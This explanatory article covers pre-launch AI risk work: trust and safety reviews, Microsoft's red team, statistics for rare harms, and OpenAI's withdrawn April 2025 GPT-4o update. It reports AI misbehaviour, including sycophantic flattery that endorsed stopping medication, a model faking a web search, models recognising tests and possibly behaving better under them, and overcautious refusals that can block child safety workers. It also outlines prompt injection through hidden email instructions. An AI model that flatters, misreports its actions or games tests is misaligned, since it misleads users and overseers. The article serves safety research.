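# How trust and safety teams study AI risks before product launches

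## What trust and safety teams do before a product launch

Trust and safety teams at technology companies set rules for products, anticipate abuse and act on harm to users. They are best known for removing posts from social networks, but they also work on unreleased products. They read the plans, try to foresee who could be harmed and how, and argue for changes. More and more of this work has concerned AI since ChatGPT made chatbots a mass product in late 2022. How much it achieves depends heavily on the teams' authority and on how early they are involved. Staff who see the first sketch of a chatbot can still ask whether teenagers should have it at all, rather than just adding a filter or a warning a week before launch.

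### From eBay to a profession

The phrase "trust and safety" comes from online commerce. In a 1999 press release, the auction site eBay announced a "SafeHarbor trust and safety program", which offered escrow and customer support to people buying from strangers. According to *Introduction to Trust & Safety*, a chapter in the Trust & Safety Professional Association's training material, "trust" meant trust among eBay's users and in the company, and "safety" meant keeping those users safe.

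Guarna (2026), in *From the virtual community to "Trust and Safety"*, gives a critical account of trust and safety at eBay, based on the company's internal and public documents. Pierre Omidyar, the founder, wanted a community whose members watched over one another. Meg Whitman, who led eBay as it became a public company, wanted a centrally regulated marketplace. Guarna argues that trust and safety reconciled the two by presenting corporate control of users as protection of users, and that other large platforms later adopted this approach. Trust and safety teams still have to protect users while working for the company that wants to launch the product.

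Before the early 2000s, almost no technology company had a dedicated trust and safety team, according to TSPA's *The Evolution of Trust & Safety*. Site owners deleted comments and blocked spammers as they saw fit. Then social networks brought far too many public posts to handle casually, and new laws on copyright and online commerce gave companies new duties, which is partly why some trust and safety teams grew out of legal departments. By the mid-2010s, the biggest social media companies employed hundreds of people and thousands of contractors in trust and safety, according to Citron and Waldman's *The Evolution of Trust and Safety* (2026).

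Trust and safety staff at different companies had little contact until February 2018, when a dozen companies described their moderation operations on the record at a Santa Clara University conference. Persuading the companies took ten months and more than a hundred phone calls, according to *A Pre-History of the Trust & Safety Professional Association (TSPA)* by Goldman, one of the association's first directors. The association's founders incorporated it in November 2019 and launched it in 2020. The field has since gained a journal and an international standard, ISO/IEC's *The safe framework* (2025), with commitments that range from product development to transparency. Citron and Waldman think the field is changing for the worse, with paperwork for regulators replacing a broader effort to make products healthy as companies cut staff.

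### The work and its neighbours

TSPA's *Key Functions and Roles* describes a division of labour that most large companies use in some form. Content policy staff write the general rules, and product policy staff adapt them to a single product, for instance by setting stricter limits on nudity in advertisements. Operations staff apply the rules, manage the moderators (many of whom work for outside firms) and handle emergencies. Investigators trace networks of abusers and study their methods. Engineers build the tools. A common one is the classifier, a program that sorts messages, images or users into categories such as harmful or harmless. Data scientists measure how much rule-breaking material gets through. In a small company, one person may do several of these jobs.

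Moderation is only part of trust and safety work. For *I Tend to Run to Problems That People Run Away From*, Shulruff and Menking (2026) interviewed 47 current and former professionals. They stress that most people in the field are not moderators, and they list analysing risks and testing new products for flaws among the field's other tasks. Team sizes vary greatly. The consultancy Deloitte interviewed 26 trust and safety leaders for DSIT's *Technology and Trust and Safety*, a report commissioned by the UK's technology ministry. The smallest team had 10 people and the largest had 40,000, including outsourced moderators.

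Outsiders often confuse trust and safety with several other groups in a company that deal with harm. The closest is the responsible AI team, which checks AI products against principles such as fairness and accountability. In *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape*, Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues (2026) place responsible AI "upstream", in the design and training of systems. They say trust and safety started with complaints and incidents and has been moving towards prevention. The two teams' work now overlaps, and many of the jobs look alike. A responsible AI specialist might examine whether a chatbot treats speakers of different dialects equally well, while a trust and safety specialist might examine how a stalker would use it.

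Model safety researchers study the AI model itself and train it, for example, to refuse dangerous requests or to resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around its restrictions. They need trust and safety staff to tell them what real abusers try, and those staff rely on them to fix problems that filters can't. Security teams protect systems and accounts from intruders. Much of what trust and safety handles involves no intrusion, since a harasser can do serious harm through ordinary messages, but both teams deal with stolen accounts and scams.

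Privacy and legal staff are in a stronger position because data protection law in most countries requires their reviews. Their work usually helps safety, but it can also conflict with it. TSPA's *SbD*, a chapter on "safety by design", gives the example of end-to-end encryption, which protects private messages but also hides child abuse. Lawyers also check whether a product exposes the company to liability. If a feature is lawful but still hurts people, trust and safety staff have to make the case against it.

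### One feature through a launch review

A launch review is the internal process a new product or feature goes through before users get it. TSPA describes a formal safety review before launch as a mark of the most mature companies, which implies that many others have none. *Embedding safety in internal policies and procedures*, guidance from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, suggests reviews from the business case through to maintenance updates.

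In an invented example, a company with a popular chatbot wants to add an "evening check-in". At nine o'clock, the chatbot would message the user to ask how the day went, and it would remember the answer for next time. The company hopes more people will come back each day.

The process starts with a two-page first description from the product manager. A trust and safety policy specialist reads it and asks whether fifteen-year-olds can use the product, whether it is on by default, and what happens when somebody answers the friendly question with "I don't want to be here any more". She needs a draft that the product team can still change, along with the name of the model, the launch date and the measure by which the team will judge success. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership (DTSP), an industry body that also drafted the international standard, recommends this early involvement, with a named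 manager responsible for acting on the feedback. Among the organisations in the DSIT interviews, 65% brought trust and safety in at the idea phase and the rest did so later, though the sample was small and DSIT itself calls it unrepresentative.

The team then writes a **risk assessment**, which describes what could go wrong, how likely and severe it is, and what the company will do about it. TSPA's *Implementing Safety by Design* also considers scale and frequency, and notes that the most common abuses, such as spam, are rarely the most severe. Part of the document for the check-in might look like this.

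| What could go wrong | Severity | Likelihood | Planned safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user mentions suicide and the chatbot answers cheerfully | Very high | Low | Classifier that brings up a crisis line |
| A teenager steers the conversation towards sex | High | Medium | Adults only, with an age check |
| A violent partner reads the stored answers on a shared phone | High | Low | Memory off by default, quick deletion |
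| A lonely user turns to the chatbot in place of friends | High | Unknown | Limit on messages, survey during rollout |
| A user coaxes out insults and posts the screenshots | Low | High | Existing language filter |

Trust and safety staff supply the cases from experience. One case is included because an investigator has seen a violent partner use stored location data. The product team has to supply facts about the design, such as how long the memory lasts and which countries and languages the product will launch in first. The company has no figure for the risk of loneliness because none of its earlier products wrote to people every night, and the teams can easily rank an "unknown" risk below a "medium" one when they set priorities.

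The policy specialist then writes the rules for the chatbot's own conduct. Each rule must be specific enough for two testers to grade the same reply the same way, and "Be supportive" is too vague for that. One usable rule requires the chatbot to acknowledge it when a user mentions wanting to die, offer a crisis line and not change the subject. Another forbids the chatbot to say that it missed the user. The product manager objects to that one because warmth is the point of the feature. The specialist and the product manager have to settle the disagreement, or the engineers who write the chatbot's instructions will decide it without them.

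**Testing** takes two main forms. An offline evaluation tests a system on a fixed set of prompts, without real users. Here trust and safety staff write 2,000 opening messages, run them through each candidate version and grade the replies against the rules to compare versions. In red teaming, testers improvise, deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm so that the company can fix the faults. In this example, a red teamer mentions skipping lunch, and when she returns on the next simulated evening, the chatbot congratulates her on her discipline. After five evenings, it is coaching an eating disorder. The fixed prompts could not have revealed this fault because it lay in the chatbot's memory and each prompt was a single message. Trust and safety staff then add multi-day conversations to the set.

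Testers need the version that users will get, including its memory feature, and enough time before launch to retest it after problems are fixed. They also need support for their own wellbeing. A child safety expert told Kelley and colleagues how hard it was to think like an abuser and then watch the model produce what an abuser would want.

**Safeguards** are measures that reduce a risk, such as filters, refusals, age limits and warnings. The most delicate one here is the classifier for suicidal messages. Stamos (2026) uses a spam filter to explain the underlying trade-off in the Stanford lecture *How do Tech Companies Work & the Basics of Trust and Safety Design*. Suppose 100 of 10,000 trial messages are real cries for help, and the classifier flags 150 messages, 90 of them correctly. Its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is 90/150, or 60%. Its recall, the share of real cases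 it catches, is 90/100, or 90%. The other ten people in distress get an ordinary reply. Engineers can make the classifier sensitive enough to catch 98 of the 100, but it then flags 400 messages and its precision drops below 25%. About 300 people who are not suicidal, such as someone complaining about their boss, are then referred to a suicide hotline. Trust and safety staff can say which error is worse, but the product team must accept that false alarms will annoy users and commit engineering time to building the classifier.

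Trust and safety staff then present their findings and recommend a course of action to whoever makes the launch **decision**. They may call a finding launch-blocking, meaning the release can't go ahead until someone resolves it. In the example, the eating-disorder fault gets that label, but the uncertainty about loneliness does not. Whether the label is binding depends on the company, and it is only advice if a product vice-president can overrule it.

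Shulruff and Menking's interviewees described having responsibility with limited autonomy, and said that colleagues often saw them as a cost or as blockers of new products. DSIT's interviewees reported much the same, and nearly all found it hard to show a commercial return. This is partly because prevented harms leave no trace, so nobody can say how many there would have been. TSPA therefore suggests also counting, for example, the share of launches that went through a risk assessment and the share of safety recommendations built in by launch day. These counts measure diligence but are a poor guide to the quality of the assessments.

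After approval, the company begins a **staged rollout**, releasing the feature to a small group first and then to larger ones if no serious problem appears. The check-in goes to employees, then to 1% of adult users in one country. Within that group the company may run an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares them with users of the old one. Suppose the test shows that people with the check-in return 8% more often. The product team reads this as success, but the same figure would also appear if some users were becoming dependent. Trust and safety staff therefore ask for further measures (late-night use, hours per person, answers to a short survey) and for a stopping point that everyone agrees on before the results are in. They also need a colleague who can switch the feature off at any hour. Even a small release can keep staff busy. On the podcast Safe Space, a professional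 working on an AI bot that was still invitation-only described drafting policy, talking to regulators about training data, and answering urgent cases at all hours.

**Monitoring** continues for as long as the feature exists. Staff read user reports and sample conversations, within limits set by privacy colleagues, and estimate prevalence, the share of users or conversations affected by a given harm. The product team has to maintain the logging and reserve time for fixes, which is hard once its engineers have moved on to the next feature.

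### What AI changes

Most of this routine is older than chatbots. It developed around products where users supplied the words and pictures and the company decided what to do with them. A generative AI product makes the content itself. Stamos calls such tools "creation surfaces" and points out that the harmful actor may now be the AI system rather than a user. Suspending an account does not fix a chatbot that gives bad advice to everyone who asks. Hash matching, a standard tool, is also much less useful for generated images. Platforms use it to catch known abuse images by comparing their digital fingerprints, or hashes, against a shared list, and a newly generated image is not on any list.

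Testers of an ordinary feature can often check every button and setting, but they can't check every message a user might type into a text box. With a vocabulary of 5,000 words, there are about 10^74 possible sequences of twenty words. Nearly all are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber the messages in any test set. The reply also depends on everything said earlier in the conversation, and many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same message can get a safe answer one day and a bad one the next. An offline evaluation can therefore test only a sample of the possible conversations.

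Launch reviews can miss model updates because companies built them around features, which have a name, an owner and a date. When the company in the example replaces its model with a newer one, the check-in keeps its design, screens and rules, but the chatbot may become more flattering or less willing to mention a crisis line. No product manager files a description because there is no new feature to describe. Unless the company treats a change of model as a launch, it will be relying on tests of the old version.

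AI also changes the tools reviewers use. Trust and safety teams have long built automated systems to spot rule-breaking content, and TSPA's *Trust & Safety Fundamentals* devotes a chapter to these systems. Some companies now automate parts of the risk review too.

### What specialists in five kinds of harm expect

The 2026 study by Kelley and colleagues is the broadest look at how practitioners see generative AI. Four of its five authors work at Google. The researchers held five six-hour workshops between March 2024 and January 2025, one each on child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams, and violent extremism. The 43 participants came from 15 countries and worked in civil society, industry and academia. They met in Google offices and knew that Google was involved in the study. Each group described memorable experiences with generative AI, heard a short lesson on the technology,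 wrote down changes they expected within one or two years, and discussed what attackers might do. Finally, the researchers asked everyone to write an optimistic story, set two years ahead, in which AI helps reduce harm. Four researchers then analyzed the transcripts, cards and video for common themes.

All five groups thought that the technology helps both attackers and defenders, but that attackers would benefit first. A romance scammer who once wrote to a handful of victims can now supervise chatbots that write to far more. Teenagers with no technical skill can use "nudification" apps on classmates, and propagandists can work in languages they do not speak. One child safety expert reported that the workload sometimes grew by a couple of hundred per cent a year while resources stagnated. Participants hoped that the technology would also improve detection, speed up investigations and reduce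 moderators' exposure to traumatic material. These hopes carry somewhat less weight because participants were asked to be hopeful in the last exercise. The researchers acknowledge a possible framing effect, though they think open discussion offset it.

The differences between the groups matter more for launch reviews. Child safety experts expected an upheaval because their defences rely on lists of known images, and attackers can now generate unlimited new ones. Scam experts, who have been in an arms race for years and already use AI, were calmer and expected both sides to speed up. Election specialists thought the effect might be modest, since false and misleading material already overwhelmed their defences. Hate and harassment experts said the system had already failed before generative AI arrived, but saw some promise in models that might one day understand coded language. Violent extremism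 experts worried that AI could assist with any of a whole chain of tasks, from recruitment to planning attacks.

Kelley and colleagues conclude that central trust and safety teams need specialists in each kind of harm and should not expect one set of rules and tools to work for all of them. These specialists could also write realistic test material for model developers. Kelley and colleagues also warn that a model that avoids every topic involving children will refuse child safety workers as well as abusers, and may push the workers towards openly available models with weaker protections.

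The study records the views of a few dozen invited experts, and its last workshop took place almost two years ago. It mostly covers people who misuse AI on purpose. The main exception came from an expert on violent extremism, who described chatbots that had encouraged users to carry out attacks, although their makers had only wanted them to be supportive. This is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with users even when doing so is untruthful or against their interests. The field's usual method is to imagine an abuser and ask what he would do, and sycophancy is hard to find that way because in these cases the user was sincere and the chatbot was doing roughly what its designers had asked.

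## Microsoft's red team and what a test can rule out

Microsoft's AI Red Team looks for faults that an attacker could exploit and faults that would hurt someone using a product in good faith. Microsoft set up the team in 2018 to find security flaws in older machine-learning systems, and widened its work as chatbots and AI assistants arrived. By October 2024 the team had tested over 100 generative AI products in more than 80 operations. SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products* reports that only 24% of those products were bare models. The rest were apps, plugins and assistants built on models. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team works and what its members have learned.

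### How the team describes a threat

The team breaks every threat into five parts: the system under test, the actor the testers imitate, the methods the actor uses, the weakness that lets those methods work, and the impact. In one example, the system is an assistant that summarises a user's email, and the actor is a scammer who sends a message with hidden instructions. The weakness is that language models often fail to separate their operator's instructions from the text they are processing, and the impact might be stolen data.

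The actor can be an ordinary user who sets off a harmful reply by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues think this is probably worse than an attacker getting the same reply on purpose, and they add that most AI safety research assumes an attacker. A tester could use the same five parts to describe a chatbot that flatters a lonely user into dependence, even though there is no attacker.

Microsoft's red team plans its tests by first identifying the harm a system could do, then working out how that harm could happen. Testers who start from a favourite method of attack tend to find problems that matter little in practice. The team asks what the system can do and where people will use it, because the same model is far more dangerous when it summarises patient records than when it helps with short stories. It also tests the whole product, including filters and databases, and usually finds that simple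 tricks work as well as mathematically sophisticated attacks.

Red teaming differs from benchmarking, which scores many models on one fixed set of questions. Benchmarks make models easy to compare, but they can only measure harms that somebody has already defined. Microsoft's testers use their own software, PyRIT, to generate prompts, run attacks and score replies in bulk. They still rely on specialists to judge replies about medicine or weapons, and on people from different cultures to say what counts as harmful in those cultures. They also need people to make emotional judgements, such as whether a reply would make someone uncomfortable.

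### Two tests about ordinary users

One of the five published case studies examines how a chatbot responds to a user in distress. In conversations of several turns, testers played people who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves. Good and bad replies are hard to tell apart in these conversations, so the team is writing guidelines with Microsoft researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe each scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky replies, and sort the possible harms to the user by severity. Bullwinkel and colleagues give no results, so outsiders cannot tell how often the chatbots failed or what Microsoft changed.

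In another case study, testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts that left gender open, such as a secretary talking to a boss, ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. A single picture of a male boss doesn't prove bias, so they needed many pictures to see whether there was a pattern. The published account includes four representative images but no totals.

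In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days, people who had long conversations with it were getting insults, threats and, in one reporter's case, declarations of love. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could push the chatbot into a tone the company had not intended, and it temporarily limited conversations to five turns. Microsoft had tested the product before release, but shorter tests had not prepared it for this behavior. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) notes that some of the early work on Bing called red teaming was open-ended exploration of what the underlying model could do, rather than an attempt to make it fail.

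### Who acts on the findings

Microsoft's red team identifies risks, and product teams are responsible for fixing them and have the staff to do so. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not describe the red team as having a veto over launches. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the company uses a separate central process to verify before release that teams have dealt with the risks appropriately. In its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* disclosure on the OECD's website, Microsoft says that red teaming and similar exercises inform decisions on whether to deploy a system at all. By this description, a red-team finding can stop a launch, but only if the people who run the review agree that it is serious enough.

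The red team needs a working system to attack, so it starts later than a policy specialist who reads the first product plan. Repeated rounds of testing make up for some of that delay. Microsoft alternated testing and repair several times while training its Phi-3 language models for safety. The central team concentrates on the highest-risk systems before deployment. DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024, which suggests that most of its work on generative AI was recent at the time.

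Since the 2025 paper, Microsoft has brought in more outsiders. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* announces an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents, along with new policies for sensitive interactions between people and AI. Microsoft says in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* that it needs outside help because no internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and specialist expertise that testing now requires. The head of the red team wrote in July 2026 that the universities' funding came without conditions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*.

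Microsoft has also built a tool called RAMPART, which turns a red team's findings into tests that engineers can repeat. Engineers can then check every later version of a model for a fault that testers found once, including updates that a launch review might miss. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft now wants continuous oversight of AI agents, which act on a user's behalf in other systems, instead of a single review before release.

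### How an organisation shapes its tests

Microsoft's red team wrote its own account, which includes little about pressure from colleagues. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, heard a good deal about that pressure from 17 people in China who did red teaming or worked close to it, including company testers, contractors, a product manager and university researchers. Eleven described testing that began only after developers had built the software, and four described testing just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive rework and a late launch.

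One contractor's team got into the back end of an AI weather product and exposed a flaw that the defenders could not fix. Leadership was furious and ordered the team to stop because it wanted the "blue team", the staff who defend the product, to win. On the fifth day of an exercise, another tester's boss hinted that a blue-team victory would avoid a lot of trouble.

Managers also narrowed the tests in advance. At a social media company, each of four colleagues monitored an assigned list of keywords, and their discussions did not go beyond the lists. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. A test like this can't find a harmful conversation that contains none of the words, so the chatbot in the earlier example that congratulated a user for skipping lunch would have passed.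 An engineer at an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second least compliant on safety because regulators would go after the worst.

Few of the interviewees drew on research with users, and when Ren and colleagues asked whom they were protecting, the answers were vague and inconsistent. A company with a therapy chatbot had advice from psychologists, but it learned from its users that the psychologists' standard questionnaires confused or annoyed people when a chatbot sent them.

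The sample is small, more than half of the participants had under a year's experience in red teaming, and the keyword lists partly reflect Chinese regulation, so the numbers don't measure how common these problems are at Microsoft. Late findings cause problems outside China too. Trust and safety workers interviewed by Shulruff and Menking also complained that colleagues saw them as blockers. Ren and colleagues recommend red teaming throughout development, while changes are still easy to make, and more research with the people who could be harmed.

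### The charge of security theatre

Feffer and colleagues go further and argue that red teaming, when companies and governments present it as the answer to every risk, comes close to "security theater", a show of protection that does little to make anyone safer. They examined six exercises with public records: Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Organisers published examples of their findings in only half of the cases, and it was often unclear whether anybody had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues also note that internal teams have conflicting interests about blocking a launch, while external teams often lack the power to block one.

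The lack of a cancelled launch is weaker evidence than it looks, because Feffer and colleagues found their cases through public reports and news stories, and a company that shelves a chatbot after a bad test has little reason to publish a report. A company may also fix a fault and then release the product, which is the purpose of the test. The complaint about missing information is harder to answer, because an outsider who doesn't know about the repairs can't distinguish a fixed fault from an ignored one. Feffer and colleagues want every report to state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the company did about the findings and which other tests it ran. They still want companies to use red teaming, which in all six cases revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

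Bullwinkel and colleagues note scepticism about how well current red teaming works and offer their own experience as a partial reply. They do not think testing can ever make an AI system completely safe. The aim, as in computer security generally, is to use repeated testing and repair, with help from regulation, to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. They also defend red teaming as a way to discover kinds of harm that no benchmark yet covers.

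Raising the cost of an attack deters scammers, who give up when a scam stops paying, but it doesn't protect a grieving user, who isn't attacking the system. That user's risk depends on how often ordinary conversations go wrong. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a red-team finding does not establish how often this happens. Testers who have obtained one harmful reply may not know how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to produce another.

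### What ten thousand clean trials allow

Suppose a company runs *n* trials that are representative of real use and sees no harm. If the true rate of harm is *p*, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the test would find at least one harmful case more than 95% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

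Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a drug trial shows no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to reviewing such trials, recommends it for samples of more than 30. The table shows the rule applied to a chatbot that has 100 million conversations.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the rate of harm | Harmful cases the test can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
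| 50 | 6% | 6,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |

The true number may be far lower than the one in the last column, or zero. Ten thousand clean trials are good evidence against a common fault, but they are compatible with 30,000 harmful cases. Showing that a new version is safer than the old one usually takes an even larger sample.

The bound is also looser for any smaller group of users. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, written for drug-safety staff, explains that the rule applies to subgroups. In that case *n* is the number of trials in the subgroup, so if only 300 of the 10,000 trials imitate teenagers, the bound for teenagers is 1%.

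*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a study that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it and for how long. Both questions apply to chatbots. If the program that grades the replies detects only half of the harmful ones, the upper bound doubles to 6/*n*. Bing's trouble began after the fifteenth message, and ten thousand trials of one message each put no limit on how often harm occurs that late in a conversation.

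### Why red-team prompts are a poor sample

The rule of three holds only for independent trials that resemble real use, and red teamers choose prompts they expect to cause failures. If a fifth of those prompts draw a harmful reply, the rate in ordinary conversations could still be far lower, even below one in a million. A test that finds no failures is no easier to interpret, because testers may have tried 20 ideas in 500 wordings each, which gives them much less information than 10,000 separate conversations. They may also never have touched the subject on which users will come to harm. Feffer and colleagues found that testers with little time kept returning to areas where bad replies were easy to get.

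Tests on hard prompts can mislead a company about whether failures in real use are rising or falling. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared four of OpenAI's GPT-5 models on prompts that had previously made a model misbehave. None of the four failed on the hard prompts about extremism, but the measured failure rate in real use rose from 0.1 per 100,000 replies with the first model to 4.6 with the last. For help with violent wrongdoing, the failure rate on hard prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, while the rate in real use fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 replies.

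Tests are also easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into tests and real traffic. It labelled at least 98.9% of the conversations from every kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations. A model that can tell the difference may behave better in tests than with users.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have been looking for ways to learn more from a small test than the number of failures. Because a chatbot's replies are partly random, each prompt has its own probability of producing a harmful answer, such as 1% or one in a million. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each prompt in a test, then predict the highest probability likely to occur in a much larger set of prompts.

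Their method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Each prompt with probability *p* gets a score of −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest-scoring prompts and extend it. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. This is accurate enough to warn a company that a fault absent from its tests will probably appear after launch. But ten points are few, and a different test set can change the line. The method also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, so it can't correct for an unrepresentative test set.

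Estimating a tiny probability for each prompt takes many samples, because a tester might need 10,000 replies to see one harmful one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number needed by using importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample from the altered version and correct for the change. A harmful reply that is 100 times as likely from the altered model counts as a hundredth of a case. With 500 samples, they can estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000.

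Their results also show that testing one reply per prompt can miss harmful answers. With one reply per request, Microsoft's Phi-4 answered 1.0% of 313 harmful requests harmfully. After 10,000 replies per request, 27.1% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. Innocuous rewording made an even greater difference. For one question about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was below one in a million, but a paraphrase raised it to 19%. A test set with only one version of each question can therefore miss a serious fault by chance.

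Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so a company that rents a model from another may be unable to use it. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids building an altered model. Its method samples from the original and keeps shifting effort towards half-written replies that look likely to end badly, although it too uses signals from inside the model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a score for grading the forecasts that still works when a method returns an estimate of exactly zero, and that can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates. The heavier penalty is sensible for a launch review, since an underestimate gives false reassurance.

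Williams and colleagues address the problem of representative prompts more directly by replaying real traffic. They take users' conversations with an older model, remove identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies. When the real rate of a kind of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the hard prompts.

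The forecasts of actual rates were less dependable. In a fault called "calculator hacking", the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The replay forecast a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. For replies that encouraged emotional reliance, the forecast was 10.6 and the real rate was 32.1. Most of the largest errors arose because the test environment did not match the live product, a problem engineers can reduce. Still, the replay's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's.

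Even a very large replay is unlikely to catch rare catastrophes. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. Unknown harms are even harder to find, because someone has to notice them. When Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 samples of real GPT-5.4 traffic for new kinds of misbehaviour, they assumed that their audit would reliably catch a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times. On that assumption, a search that finds nothing new rules out new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, compared with 1 in 233,000 under the rule of three alone.

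The replay also depends on having old conversations that resemble the new ones. That is a reasonable assumption when a company replaces one general chatbot with another, but much less reasonable for a new feature like the evening check-in, because no user has yet had a chatbot write to them every night.

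## OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. The updated chatbot flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. This behaviour was common enough for users to notice almost at once, unlike the one-in-a-million failures that testers struggle to find. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, but none of the tests measured sycophancy.

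Most of what outsiders know about the review comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company posted on 2 May. In a blog post of the same title, the software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's post to a good postmortem of a service outage.

### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April, and it reached all users on Friday. In its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI described "subtle changes" that would make the chatbot more proactive and better at guiding conversations. Chief executive Sam Altman announced that the update had improved ChatGPT's intelligence and personality. He soon conceded that it "glazes too much", slang for excessive praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

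Over the weekend, OpenAI's staff watched the usage data while users posted examples. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a user who asked as a joke about opening a "soggy cereal cafe". The chatbot replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists a report of a dangerous reply, in which the chatbot endorsed a user's decision to stop taking medication.

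By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the update was not good enough. Late that night, engineers changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user's first message. This was quick, but a system prompt changes a model's behaviour less than further training does. On Monday 28 April, the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. Free users had the old version by Tuesday morning, and Altman said paying users would get it later that day.

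### What each review step could catch

OpenAI's post describes a review with several steps, but only the safety evaluations had an explicit power to block a launch.

| Step | What it measured | Power to block the launch | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | None stated | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | How the model felt to experienced staff in conversation | Advice to the people deciding | "Slightly off", according to some testers |
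| Safety evaluations | Mainly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Yes | No failure reported |
| Frontier-risk checks and red teaming | Severe dangers such as bioweapons, resistance to known harms, and new risks | Part of the safety evaluations | None reported |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | None stated | Users liked the new version |

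In the spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", people who know the Model Spec (OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave) look for problems that quantitative tests don't detect. OpenAI also had tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it used them mostly to track progress, so a poor score did not automatically stop a release.

OpenAI reserves red teaming for its most advanced models and for risky new kinds of products. A personality change in an existing model does not obviously qualify as either. The safety tests that could block a launch focused on malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch flattery by the model.

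The review OpenAI describes starts with a finished candidate model. The company had tested the training changes separately before combining them, but it does not mention assessing beforehand what could go wrong if it rewarded the model for pleasing users.

### How ratings can teach a model to flatter

Engineers start with a model that has learned from a large body of text. They train it on examples of ideal answers, then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply. Their relative weights determine which reply scores highest overall when no reply is best on every signal.

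The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company has not published how much weight it gave each signal, but a hypothetical example shows how added rewards can shift the balance toward sycophancy.

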